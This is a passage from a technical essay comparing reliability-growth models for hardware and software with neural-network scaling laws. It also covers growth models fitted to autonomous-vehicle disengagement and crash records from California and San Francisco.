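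In Miller's model this power is −(1 + 1/η). A value of −1.5 means that η is 2 and the growth rate is 0.5, which is well within the range for hardware. A value of −1 means that η is effectively infinite and the growth rate is 1. If both readings are right, reliability should improve faster on log-log axes once the frequent bugs are gone. However, this evidence comes from operating systems and other large programs. The hardware records contain too few failures per mode to measure a distribution of rates in the same way.

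For text, it isn't clear what should count as a pattern. Single words are the obvious candidate, and their frequencies have an η of about 1, since the second most common word appears about half as often as the first and the third about a third as often. That would give a data exponent close to zero, well below most of the measured values. To match those, the patterns would have to be something other than words, with frequencies that fall faster. Hutter acknowledges that the model is an unrealistic description of deep learning and doesn't know whether the formula for the exponent holds outside it.

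### What a growth curve reveals about the list

A power law of rates is only one possibility. Miller's results for flaws and Hutter's for patterns agree on what other lists would produce:

| How rates or frequencies change down the list | How failure intensity or error falls |
|---|---|
| All equal, in a limited list | Exponentially |
| Each a constant fraction of the one before | As 1/*t* or 1/*D*, a slope of 1 |
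| As rank to the power −η | As a power law with slope 1 − 1/η |

Evidence also supports the middle row. In experiments for NASA, researchers debugged the same programs many times, starting with all the bugs each time, to estimate the rate of every bug. The rates often fell by a roughly constant ratio from one bug to the next. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, favour another pattern, in which the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve, and they describe how a program's structure could produce it.

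If engineers knew the exact average curve, they could in principle work out the whole list of rates, because no two lists give the same curve. But they have only a single record with a few dozen failures. Miller shows that several well-known reliability models, including Crow's, are special cases or limits of one family with three parameters, and that there is no clear boundary between them. A model that assumes unlimited flaws can easily fit a record better than the limited-flaw model that generated it.

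Miller (1987), in *Software Reliability Models for Fault-Tolerant Avionics Computers and Related Topics*, concludes that it is hard to justify using Duane's model alone, because there is almost no reason to rule out other lists in advance. Miller also concludes that it is unreasonable to expect accurate predictions very far into the future.

A simulation by Braun and Paine shows how little we can learn from a model's fit. They generated 180 artificial test histories for systems with 5, 10 or 15 failure modes and three ranges of failure rates. In the lowest range, the modes caused 0.5 to 2.5 failures per 1,000 hours. Each mode stopped after a random number of failures, three on average, to represent a fix by engineers. Unfixable failures occurred throughout at a rate of 3 per 1,000 hours. Each test ended soon after 4,500 hours.

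Nothing in this set-up follows a power law. There are few modes, their rates are similar, and the failure intensity levels off. Braun and Paine fitted Duane's line, Crow's model and a third model, in which the intensity depends on the number of failures so far instead of on time. Neither graphs nor goodness-of-fit tests were sensitive enough to distinguish the models.

The models differed only in how well their estimates matched the simulated failures. Duane's line matched the cumulative MTBF best, while the other two were better for the times between successive failures. All three did better with more modes and higher rates, mainly because there were more failures to fit. A straight-looking growth curve is therefore weak evidence that flaw rates follow a power law, and even weaker evidence that hardware and neural networks improve for the same reason.

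### When the flaws run out

Assuming an unlimited list of flaws is a mathematical convenience. With a finite list, the failure intensity has a strict upper limit, which Bishop and Bloomfield published in 1996 in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*.

A single flaw contributes λe^(−λ*t*) to the expected intensity at time *t*. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero shows that this is largest when λ = 1/*t*, where it equals 1/(e*t*), with e ≈ 2.718. No flaw can contribute more than this, whatever its rate. For a system that starts with *N* flaws and gets perfect fixes,

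failure intensity at time *t* ≤ *N*/(e*t*)

The bound requires no assumption about how the rates are distributed. It is conservative, because the intensity reaches it only if every flaw has a rate of exactly 1/*t*. But the bound falls with a slope of 1, so an intensity that falls with a shallower slope would eventually exceed it. A growth rate below 1 therefore can't last forever unless the number of flaws is unlimited.

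The next table compares the example machine with one that has only the first 100 flaws on the same list. Intensities are in failures per hour.

| Test hours | Unlimited flaws | First 100 flaws only | Bound for 100 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.089 | 0.079 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.018 | 0.037 |
| 10,000 | 0.0089 | 0.0014 | 0.0037 |
| 100,000 | 0.0028 | 0.00000002 | 0.00037 |

By hour 100, the two machines should have had 17.2 and 16.2 failures, a difference too small to distinguish easily from random variation. By hour 10,000, one fails six times as often as the other. The straight line for unlimited flaws crosses the bound at about 1,700 hours, so the machine with 100 flaws must have departed from that line by then. Its reliability eventually improves far faster than a power law because its engineers are removing the last flaws.

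Real systems may not get that far, because fixes are imperfect and can add new flaws to the list.

The same ceiling applies to the memorising learner. With *N* patterns, its expected error after *D* examples can't exceed about *N*/(e*D*), and once it has seen nearly all the patterns, the error falls exponentially. This happened with the 20,469 words. On this theory, a language model whose loss still follows a shallow power law after hundreds of billions of tokens would need an enormous supply of unlearned patterns.

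The bound can be useful because it needs only an estimate of *N* and a test time. *Software Reliability Evaluation*, a chapter of a British defence manual, presents it as a way to conservatively estimate the MTBF of software after a period of use. The bound is little help in guaranteeing very low failure rates. Even if a system started with a single flaw, guaranteeing an expected rate of one failure in a billion hours would take 368 million hours of testing, or about 42,000 years.

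Brady and colleagues independently reached a similar result in work first presented in May 1996. Their bound is *k*/*t*, where *k* is less than the initial number of bugs. A bound of this form follows if the intensity never rises during the test. The system has then failed at least as often in the past as it does now, so the current intensity multiplied by *t* can't exceed the number of bugs removed so far. This bound is looser than *N*/(e*t*) by a factor of up to e.

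They go further and argue that in large programs the failure rate stays close to *k*/*t* over a wide range of test times. Testing for 10,000 hours would then give an MTBF of about 10,000 hours at best, and usually less. The bound doesn't imply this, because it only limits how high the failure rate can be. If all the bugs had the same rate, for example, the program's failure rate would stay within the bound but fall exponentially.

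For the failure rate to stay near *k*/*t*, the bugs must be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many that cause a failure every 100 to 1,000 hours as every 1,000 to 10,000 hours. This is the constant-ratio list in the middle row of the earlier table. Brady and colleagues interpret the rarer IBM bugs as fitting this pattern. Most hardware growth rates are well below 1, so they don't fit it.

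These results all assume that the conditions of use stay the same, because a flaw's rate depends on how often the system meets the conditions that trigger it. Brady and colleagues report from their own experience that a debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns, but that a new tester often finds several important bugs quickly. Debugging with the old tests had removed the bugs those tests were likely to trigger and few others. The memorising learner has the same weakness, since patterns that were rare in its training data may be common where people use it.

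## Other explanations, and where the two processes differ

A long list of rare flaws could produce both curves, but other mechanisms also produce straight lines on log-log axes. Two rival explanations of neural learning curves date from 2026. In hardware tests, part of the slope may come from how engineers run the program.

### A slope fixed by the softmax function

Liu and Gore base their claim that the data exponent is about one third on softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. For scores *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on,

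probability of option *i* = e^(*y*ᵢ) / Σ e^(*y*ⱼ)

If there are two options and the best one's score is 5 higher, its probability is 99.3 percent. Only an infinite lead would make it 100 percent, so a network has to keep enlarging its scores to bring the probability closer to that limit.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, worked out how slowly this happens. The argument is easiest to follow with two options. Let *s* be the overall scale of the scores and *g* a measure of how clear-cut an example is, so that the right answer leads by *s* × *g*. The loss on that example is

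ln(1 + e^(−*sg*))

For a clear case with *g* = 1, doubling *s* from 10 to 20 cuts the loss from 0.00005 to 0.000000002. For a close call with *g* = 0.05, the same doubling cuts it only from 0.47 to 0.31, so as *s* grows, close calls soon make up nearly all of the average loss. If the values of *g* extend smoothly down to zero, the share of examples that are still close calls is proportional to 1/*s*, and so is the average loss.

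Training increases *s* at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 1/*s*². Therefore

d*s*/dτ ∝ 1/*s*²

*s* ∝ τ^(1/3)

reducible loss ∝ 1/*s* ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the step sizes. Halving the reducible loss takes 8 times as much training, and cutting it tenfold takes 1,000 times as much.

This derivation doesn't use the frequencies of patterns, which is its main difference from the rare-pattern account. It also describes a training curve, not a learning curve. Liu and Gore apply the exponent to dataset size because large language models usually see each piece of text once, so more training steps mean more data.

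#### Switching the softmax off

The best evidence for this account comes from a toy single-layer network that Liu and colleagues trained to copy the outputs of another network. They made the input vary more in some directions than in others, following a power law with an adjustable exponent. With softmax, the slope was one third whatever the exponent. Without softmax, inputs that varied equally in all directions gave an exponential decline, and an exponent of 2 gave a slope of about 0.5. The formula they derived for the slope without softmax is 1 − 1/η, the same as the rare-pattern result.

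So in this network, softmax determines which explanation is right only when the target probabilities are sharply peaked. With flatter targets, the loss fell roughly exponentially even with softmax.

#### Fits to language models

Pythia is a family of language models whose developers published copies saved during training. Liu and Gore measured the loss of 13 copies of each of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. When they let the exponent vary, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.37 across four representative models. They also fitted the Chinchilla and Farseer runs with the exponent fixed at one third, leaving out some Chinchilla runs with very little training data.

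The fixed-exponent fits are weak evidence, because much lower exponents also fit the Farseer runs. The Pythia result is stronger evidence, but each model's floor was also free to vary, and a different floor would change the slope.

It is less clear which part of the network is responsible. The early version of the theory concerned the output layer, which scores every possible next token. Liu and colleagues estimate that the power law starts when *s* passes about 4.55, and that the output layer's target for real text is at least 6.87. If the true target is near that minimum, the power law could hold only over a narrow range of *s*. The clearest toy results used a much larger target, 577. In Pythia, the output scores do stop growing partway through training, while the loss keeps falling.

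Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, therefore point to attention, the part of the network that selects which earlier tokens to use. Attention has its own softmax functions. They found that some attention scores in the largest Pythia model keep growing late in training, with an exponent of about one third. They also trained a small model to match another model's raw output scores, which bypasses the output softmax. The output scores levelled off, but some attention scores kept growing and the loss still had a tail with a slope of about one third.

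This experiment is good evidence that the output layer isn't the only cause. But different proposed causes predict the same exponent, so a slope of one third can't by itself identify the cause. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, similarly treats a matching exponent as a reason to test a theory about network width further, by checking whether the loss responds as predicted when the width or the data's statistics change.

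Comparing this loss to hardware failures has another problem. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, 2026) points out that enlarging all the scores doesn't change their order. In the paper's simplified theory, the network's first choice is already right every time, and the loss falls only because the network becomes more confident. A hardware failure intensity can't fall this way because it counts only actual failures.

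### A slope set by the statistics of language

Cagnetta and colleagues' 2026 paper on natural language starts from a different idea, that a model trained on more text can make use of tokens further back. They derive the slope from two properties of the text:

correlation between tokens *n* places apart ∝ *n*^(−*r*)

remaining uncertainty about the next token, given the previous *n* ∝ *n*^(−*u*)

The second quantity is the conditional entropy, minus the value it would reach with unlimited context.

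Any correlation estimated from *D* tokens contains sampling noise proportional to *D*^(−1/2). A model can learn to use tokens *n* places back only if their correlation with the next token stands out from this noise. The longest usable distance is therefore proportional to *D*^(1/(2*r*)). If the model makes nearly full use of everything within that distance, its reducible loss is the uncertainty that remains:

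reducible loss ∝ *D*^(−*u*/(2*r*))

In a collection of simple stories, *r* was 0.88 and *u* was 0.325, which gives a slope of 0.185. Ten times as much text would let a model use text from 3.7 times as far back and would cut the reducible loss by about a third. In Wikipedia articles, *r* was 0.94 and *u* was 0.265, which gives a slope of 0.141.

In Cagnetta and colleagues' training runs, the measured slope for the stories matched the prediction within the margins of error over up to 10 of the 12 smallest datasets. For Wikipedia, it matched over all eight.

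They also ran a more demanding test, using a separate learning curve for each context length. The theory predicts that these curves should merge into one when the dataset size is divided by *n*^(2*r*) and the loss is multiplied by *n*^*u*, and they nearly did. Moving *r* or *u* well away from the measured values generally made the match worse, although one type of model matched better with a lower *r*.

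The prediction depends on trained models as well as text, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated *u* from the models' losses. Counting every long sequence in the text would have taken far too much data. Several quite different kinds of model gave similar values, so *u* seems to be a property of the text. A bigger limitation is that the models learned to use a few tens of tokens of context, whereas leading models can take in more than 100,000.

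Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore object that the analysis ignores irreducible loss, and that this omission would make the measured slopes too shallow. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories could be right at different stages of training. The statistics of the text would set the slope early on, and softmax would set it once the model's probabilities became sharply peaked. The slope should then steepen from below 0.2 to about one third.

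In the language-statistics account, a pattern is harder to learn when the words it relates are farther apart, whereas in the rare-pattern account the difficulty comes from rarity. Under the language-statistics account, two collections of text with identical word frequencies could therefore have different learning-curve slopes if their long-range correlations differed.

### Engineering effort and test severity

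Hardware slopes also have explanations that don't depend on the list of flaws. Suppose a machine has many faults, each of which causes a failure once every 100 hours on average. If engineers fix every fault the first time it appears, the failure intensity falls exponentially. Now suppose they do this only for the first 50 hours, and the share of failures that leads to a fix then declines in inverse proportion to test time, to one in two at hour 100 and one in 20 at hour 1,000. After hour 50, the failure intensity follows a power law with a slope of 0.5, even though every fault causes failures at the same rate.

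This example is artificial, but effort does affect real slopes. In Crow's 56-failure record, the failure modes that engineers fixed during the test gave a growth rate of about 0.5, while the whole record gave 0.07. The timing of fixes also matters. The planning method that the National Academies describe includes the average delay before a fix among the factors managers can influence. A constant delay only shifts the curve to the right, but delays that get longer during the program make it shallower.

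Changes in test severity can distort the slope just as much. If a design improves with a true slope of 0.5, its failure intensity falls by a factor of 3.2 between hour 100 and hour 1,000. If the later testing is harsher and doubles every failure rate, the measured intensity falls by a factor of only 1.6, which gives an apparent slope of 0.20. If the later testing is milder and halves every failure rate, the apparent slope is 0.80. The range from 0.20 to 0.80 is wider than the historical range for systems tested by time or distance, which is 0.23 to 0.53.

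The National Academies warn that reliability can also appear to decline when developers add new functions to a system. They cite Crow's 2008 method for checking, at planned points in a program, whether the mix of test conditions has stayed consistent. Researchers who measure learning curves can avoid the problem by testing every model on the same examples.

### An engineer's fix and a training update

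When the hypothetical generator's connector shakes loose, an engineer traces the failure to one cause and redesigns one part. In ordinary training, nobody diagnoses individual mistakes. The training algorithm calculates how to change each parameter to make the right answer more probable, then adjusts all the parameters slightly. Because the network uses the same parameters for many inputs, each update also affects its answers to inputs it has never seen.

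Learning one example often helps a network get similar ones right, while a hardware fix usually helps only with the failure mode it was designed for. But generalization doesn't necessarily change the slope. The machine from the derivation has a slope of 0.5. If each failure led engineers to fix ten flaws with similar rates instead of one, the failure intensity would eventually be about a third as high, but the slope would still be 0.5. The slope would change only if the number of related flaws fixed together grew or shrank as the flaws became rarer.

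Shared parameters also mean that learning one thing can damage another. Similarly, in the earlier comparison of two separately trained models, the better one was still much worse on about 5 percent of tokens. Zou and colleagues exclude this kind of damage by assuming that more data never makes any pattern worse and that patterns barely interfere with each other. Hardware fixes can cause new failures too, but engineers can inspect and retest the parts that a design change affects.

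Hardware programs improve only in response to failures, whereas ordinary training uses examples whether or not the network gets them wrong. Training still depends partly on error, because each update is proportional to the gap between the network's probabilities and the right ones. An example that the network already answers correctly with great confidence changes almost nothing.

At a growth rate of 0.34, cutting failure intensity tenfold takes about 870 times as much test time. But failures become rarer along the way, so engineers have only about 87 times as many to investigate. A network whose learning curve has the same slope would have to process about 870 times as many examples to cut its error tenfold, including all those it already handled well.

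Hardware also wears out. Seals harden and bearings loosen, so an old prototype may fail more often even though its design has improved. Crow's model can describe a rising failure rate, with β above 1, but the curve can't separate the effects of ageing from those of design changes. A stored network doesn't age, although its failure rate can rise if people start using it differently.

### Two kinds of floor

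Unaddressed failure modes make a hardware reliability curve level off, and irreducible error does the same to a neural learning curve. The hardware floor is partly a management decision, because engineers often leave a failure mode alone when a fix is too expensive or isn't feasible, and a larger budget might change that. More training data wouldn't lower irreducible error. Replacing blurred photographs with sharper ones would lower it, but that changes the task.

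Engineers can also measure the floor on their failure rate more directly. In Crow's record, the failure modes that engineers never fixed caused 10 failures in 400 hours. Even if they had fixed everything else perfectly, the MTBF would be only about 40 hours. Researchers usually have to infer irreducible error from the shape of the learning curve, so two fits to the same runs can give very different estimates of it.

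### Stress testing and data selection

Stress testing uses conditions such as heat or vibration to make failures happen sooner. If the stress makes every failure mode ten times as frequent, one hour of testing is equivalent to ten hours without the stress. This shifts the curve but doesn't change its slope. The slope changes only if the stress affects rare modes differently from common ones.

The rare-flaw derivation shows by how much. Suppose failure rates in normal service fall with rank as *i*^(−η), but rates during the test fall as *i*^(−θ). After *t* hours, engineers have found roughly the first *t*^(1/θ) modes. Adding up the service rates of the remaining modes gives

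slope in service = (η − 1)/θ

The failure intensity during the test falls with a slope of 1 − 1/θ. The same formulas apply to a memorising learner if developers change the mix of training examples, where *t* is the number of examples. The table uses η = 1.5.

| Test or training data | θ | Slope on the test or training mix | Slope in normal use | Testing or data for a tenfold gain in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
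| Same mix as normal use | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1,000 times |
| Rare cases boosted | 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.42 | about 250 times |
| Rare cases cut back | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 10,000 times |

The slope measured on the test can therefore be badly misleading. Boosting rare cases improves reliability in normal use the fastest, even though progress on the test looks slowest because failures keep occurring. This improvement depends on the stress exposing faults that matter in service. A harsh test can also cause failures that would never happen in service, and fixing those does not improve reliability for users.

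The same warning applies to data selection. Zou and colleagues say that discarding data to reduce the share of rare patterns gives a steeper learning curve. Their formula uses the same distribution for training and testing, so the curve is steeper when the model is tested on the reduced mix. On the original mix it would be shallower, as the last row shows. The image experiments in which error fell faster than a power law discarded the least useful examples, not the rarest.

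Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) write in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review for physicists, that data preparation can change the exponent in practice too. They add that the exponent can depend on how a network learns its internal features, and that the power-law form may be partly an artefact of restrictive fits.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

The three explanations of neural learning curves predict different results for some feasible experiments.

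| Experiment | Rare patterns | Softmax | Language statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change how fast pattern frequencies fall with rank | Slope changes | Slope stays near one third | Slope changes only if correlations or conditional entropy do |
| Shuffle the sentences but keep each one intact | Slope stays the same if patterns fit within a sentence | Slope stays near one third | Slope changes once models use earlier sentences |
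| Train for longer on the same large dataset | Gains stop once the model has learned every pattern in it | Gains continue | Gains stop at the longest usable distance |
| Count wrong first choices instead of loss | Errors fall with the same slope | Errors need not fall | No specific prediction |

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) ran something close to the first experiment. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict random walks between 8,192 points. Each point had about 13 randomly chosen neighbours, all equally likely to come next. The reducible loss followed a power law with a slope of 0.75, even though nothing in the data did. The squared error of an exponential fit was 24 times as large.

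Making some steps much more likely than others hardly changed the slope, which went from 0.749 to 0.741. The slope was 0.51 for real text and 0.46 to 0.55 for three kinds of artificial text of varying complexity. These results are evidence against the simplest rare-pattern account, in which a power-law slope must come from power-law frequencies. But the slopes are also well above the one third predicted by the softmax theory. A distribution with thirteen equally likely next steps may not be peaked enough for that theory to apply, but this doesn't explain the result for real text. The networks for real text had only two layers and saw 100 tokens at a time, so larger models may behave differently.

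Another approach is to measure how often the patterns occur. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites a study of a Pythia model in which the frequency of learned patterns fell with rank, with an exponent of about 1.24. For that exponent, the rare-pattern formula gives a slope of 0.19, well below the 0.31 to 0.37 that Liu and Gore measured for the same family. This is evidence against the rare-pattern account, but the result depends on how a pattern is defined. For topics in academic research, the exponent was about 1.24 overall but ranged from 1 for broad fields to between 3 and 4 for narrow ones, which includes the 1.5 needed for a slope of one third.

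The effect of frequencies may also depend on how a network stores what it learns. Networks often represent more features than they have internal dimensions, so the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. In toy experiments, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*) found that the slope over training time depended on the data when networks learned features one after another, but was about 1 regardless of the data when there was superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*) found a similar difference when they varied network size instead of training time. A convincing test would therefore need full language models trained on versions of the same text with different pattern frequencies.

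For hardware, the most useful observation is whether late failures come from new failure modes or old ones. If engineers fix faults promptly and the slope comes from rare flaws, most late failures should be the first from their mode. If the slope comes from declining effort, most should be repeats. In the second half of Crow's record, 19 failures came from modes that the engineers fixed during or after the test. Seven were the first from their mode, and the other 12 were repeats from modes that the engineers had postponed fixing.

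## Reliability growth models fitted to AI systems in service

Developers of automated cars follow a cycle close to test-analyze-fix. The cars log failures on the road, and the developers then retrain or reprogram the software, which includes neural networks. Researchers have fitted growth models to these logs in several studies. Failure rates fell for some companies, but the records are too incomplete to show that the decline followed a power law.

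Most of the data come from California, which requires companies that test automated cars with a safety driver to report disengagements, in which the driver takes over for safety or the system gives up control. The studies below cover 2014 to 2022, so they describe older software than the cars use now.

### Disengagements in California

Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, used the records of the two companies that had tested most. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, had driven over 1.4 million miles, and General Motors' Cruise had driven about 141,000. Merkel compared two models from software engineering. In the Musa-Okumoto model, each failure leads to a fix that lowers the failure intensity by the same percentage:

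intensity after *n* failures = λ₀ × e^(−θ*n*)

intensity after *t* miles = λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θ*t*)

After enough miles, the failure intensity falls as 1/*t*, a power law with a slope of 1, which is steeper than the growth rates recorded for hardware. The other model, the Gompertz curve, is S-shaped. Failures are infrequent at first, become more frequent as testers get better at finding faults, and then become less frequent again.

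The Musa-Okumoto model fitted better than the Gompertz model. Its standard error was 2.5 for both Waymo and Cruise, while the Gompertz errors were 5.7 for Waymo and 7.6 for Cruise. Merkel then fitted the models to the first two-thirds of the months and compared their forecasts with the remaining months. The Musa-Okumoto forecast was somewhat too low for Waymo and too high for Cruise, and the Gompertz fit failed altogether. However, Merkel fitted cumulative counts, which change smoothly and can make a model look more accurate than it is, as they do in a Duane plot.

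A stricter test forecasts each failure from the ones before it. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) did this for 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months, using eight models, including Duane's. Most forecasts were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, and Musa-Okumoto was the best calibrated. Adjusting each model for its past errors removed much of the bias. Duane's model and three others then gave similar forecasts, with a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

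These forecasts covered only the next disengagement. The 2019 paper also warns that a good forecasting record can't show whether the latest software change has made the cars less reliable. If a new release made the cars fail ten times as often, the forecast would stay the same until the next failure.

### Two analyses of the same four companies

Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, studied 482 cars belonging to Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox from December 2017 to November 2019. They let the disengagement rate per mile change with calendar time, and compared the Musa-Okumoto and Gompertz models with a Weibull curve that levels off and with a spline, a flexible curve with no fixed formula. They didn't test Crow's power law.

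Of the three standard models, Gompertz fitted best for Waymo and Cruise, Weibull for Pony AI and Musa-Okumoto for Zoox. All three fitted Waymo's data about equally well, scoring within one point of each other on AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. The spline scored 13 points better than any of them, which suggests that the rate changed in ways none of the three could describe.

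Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, re-analysed the same data using each company's monthly totals. They also allowed for more variation between months than the Poisson distribution predicts. The table compares the results; the ranges in the last column are approximate 95 percent intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Company | Disengagements | Miles | Rate per 1,000 miles | Fitted rate at start and end, Hong and colleagues | Monthly change in rate, Pan and colleagues |
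|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710,000 | 0.083 | 0.1 to 0.05 | −2.1% (−5.1% to +1.0%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,279,000 | 0.120 | 0.2 to 0.05 | −7.0% (−9.1% to −4.7%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191,000 | 0.225 | 10 to 0.1 | −13.6% (−20.4% to −6.2%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | 0.6 throughout | +0.8% (−3.6% to +5.5%) |

Only Cruise shows clear improvement over many miles of driving. Pony AI's hundredfold gain depends on its first 200 days, when all the disengagements came from two cars that drove about 10 miles a day.

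Waymo had by far the most miles, but its trend could be due to chance. Its monthly disengagement counts varied about twice as much as expected under a Poisson process. Crow's model also assumes a Poisson process, so its confidence bounds would be too narrow for these data. Hong and colleagues describe Waymo's rate as decreasing, but their fitted parameters imply that it rose from 0.076 to 0.094 disengagements per 1,000 miles over the first eight months, then fell to 0.056.

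### What else can change the rate

A disengagement depends on the safety driver as well as the software. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that the disengagement rate isn't a safety indicator, partly because drivers sometimes step in unnecessarily or fail to step in when they should. If drivers came to trust the cars and intervened half as often, the rate would halve even if the software stayed the same.

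The choice of routes also affects the disengagement rate. Suppose a car disengages 0.5 times per 1,000 miles in the city and 0.05 times on highways. If the company cuts city driving from 80 to 20 percent of its miles, the overall rate falls from 0.41 to 0.14, again with the same software. Real programs may instead move to harder conditions as the cars improve, which would hide progress. Hong and colleagues had no data on speed, type of road or vehicle model, so they couldn't separate these effects.

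The miles in the California records also leave out much of the testing. Merkel notes that Waymo used simulation and a private test track, and was moving much of its road testing to Arizona, which didn't require companies to report disengagements. Fixes from all this testing presumably went into the California cars. Merkel also warns that if regulators set a maximum disengagement rate, companies might tell drivers not to take over in borderline cases.

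Software releases cause a different problem. Suppose a company drives 100,000 miles with a release that fails once per 1,000 miles, then another 100,000 with one that fails once per 5,000. The record should contain about 120 failures, and Crow's estimators would give a growth rate of about 0.32, close to the average for hardware. But reliability improved only once, when the release changed. The fitted current rate would also be 0.41 failures per 1,000 miles, about twice the true value of 0.2. An analyst who had the release dates could compare the two versions directly.

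Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, fitted a power law to disengagements that Waymo attributed to software in its San Francisco cars. They didn't know which software version each car ran, so they assumed that a group of cars introduced between December 2020 and November 2021 all ran the same one. The disengagements became more frequent and then fell sharply after about six months. The power law fitted this pattern poorly, and they concluded that they couldn't use it for forecasting.

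The result also depended on the type of failure. Disengagements that occurred because the car's sensing system failed to detect objects accurately showed no improvement. After about 100 days, they occurred at a nearly constant rate of one per car every four years. Measured by distance, they became more frequent, especially beyond 18,000 miles. A single curve for all disengagements would have hidden this difference between failure types.

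### Missing exposure and software versions

Researchers outside the companies have few other data to work with. In *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) set up a public repository to make such data easier to find. They say that developers often put accuracy and speed ahead of reliability, and that companies treat failure data as proprietary. Existing datasets are scattered across disciplines that use different terms.

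Those datasets also define failure differently. In the California data, a failure is a disengagement of the whole car. Another study that Zheng and colleagues describe counts errors in a simulated car's perception system. A car may misjudge an object many times without disengaging, so one growth curve can't describe both counts. For chatbots, Zheng and colleagues suggest that an error rate per task may be more meaningful than a rate over time.

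Pan and colleagues consider missing exposure data a central problem. Exposure is the amount of use during which failures could have occurred, such as miles, hours or tasks. In the California data, Waymo had nearly four times as many disengagements as Zoox but about a seventh as many per mile. Without the mileage, Waymo would appear the least reliable of the four companies.

Collections of news reports about AI failures usually have no exposure data. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) examined 126 cases in one such database and judged that 72 involved reliability. Of these, 29 involved deaths or injuries. The cases help identify causes, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. A rising number of reports could mean that AI is becoming less reliable, that more people are using it or that journalists are paying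 more attention.

The second major gap in the record is the version of the system that failed. Pan and colleagues propose treating every retraining or policy change as a repair and comparing failure rates before and after it. For AI agents, which carry out tasks using other software, the record would also have to include the tools, memory and permissions in use. A change to any of these can introduce new failures, so evidence about one configuration may not apply to the next.

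They found no field repository that combines failures with exposure and configuration in this way. DR-AIR has no data on agents built from language models. The same statistical methods could apply to these agents, with exposure measured in tool calls or hours of work instead of miles, but analysts would first need the logs.

The California data also don't show how much training data each software version used, so a growth rate per mile can't be converted into a data exponent. Miles driven measure the cars' exposure to failure, and developers may train on only a small, selected part of what the cars record, along with simulated driving.

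### Crashes of driverless taxis

Crashes are closer to what the public cares about, and a robotaxi without a safety driver can't rely on someone in the car to prevent them. Jäger and colleagues counted 21 crashes of Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco from March 2022 to February 2024, over about 1.24 million miles. In most of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo car that had stopped in traffic.

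For comparison, they used a study in which human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco had one crash every 15,414 miles between 2016 and 2018. Waymo's cars had one every 59,000 miles, about a quarter of the human rate. The authors prefer to compare only crashes for which the driver or car was mainly responsible. They read the reports and judged Waymo to be at fault in five crashes, or one every 248,000 miles. For the human drivers, they assumed fault in half the crashes, which gives one every 30,800 miles.

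The resulting eightfold advantage is less convincing than the fourfold one, because the authors judged fault case by case only for Waymo's crashes. Neither comparison is exact. The study of human drivers missed some crashes, which makes those drivers look safer. The authors also counted a crash as driverless when it was unclear from the report whether a test driver was present, which may make Waymo look worse. The two sets of crashes also come from different years.

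This is evidence that the cars had a low crash rate, but it doesn't show how fast the rate was falling. Five at-fault crashes are too few to estimate a growth rate, and the average covers two years in which the software may have changed. There is even less evidence about injuries, because the authors thought that between zero and two of the five crashes carried a meaningful risk of injury, depending on how they interpreted the reports.

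### One process that declines and one that stays constant

Conventional software models often assume that testing will eventually remove all faults. Hong, Lian and colleagues give two reasons why this may not hold for AI: an AI system depends more on its surroundings than ordinary software does, and its algorithm may have built-in errors that testing can't remove. They describe a model Bastani and Chen proposed in 1990, which treats the failures of AI systems as two independent Poisson processes, one with a failure rate that declines over time and one with a constant rate.

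If the declining process follows Duane's law, the total is

failure intensity = *k* × *t*^(−α) + *c*

The sum of a declining failure rate and a constant one has the same form as a neural learning curve with irreducible error. Suppose that after a million miles a fleet has 9 failures per million miles from the declining process and 1 from the constant one, and that α is 0.5. By 100 million miles the total has fallen from 10 to 1.9, and by 10 billion it is 1.09. The first hundredfold increase in driving cuts the failure rate by a factor of about five, and the second cuts it by less than half.

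Waymo's disengagements in San Francisco partly match this description, since those due to software eventually declined and those due to perception didn't. But a flat rate over a few years doesn't prove that a failure is permanent. Harder routes could have offset improvements in perception, and a new sensor or network could lower the constant rate. The constant *c* therefore describes one design under one set of conditions, much as growth potential does for hardware.

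Estimating *c* is as hard as estimating the floor of a language model's learning curve. For rare failures such as fatal crashes, telling a high *c* from a low one could require an enormous amount of driving.

### Forecasting when automated vehicles will arrive

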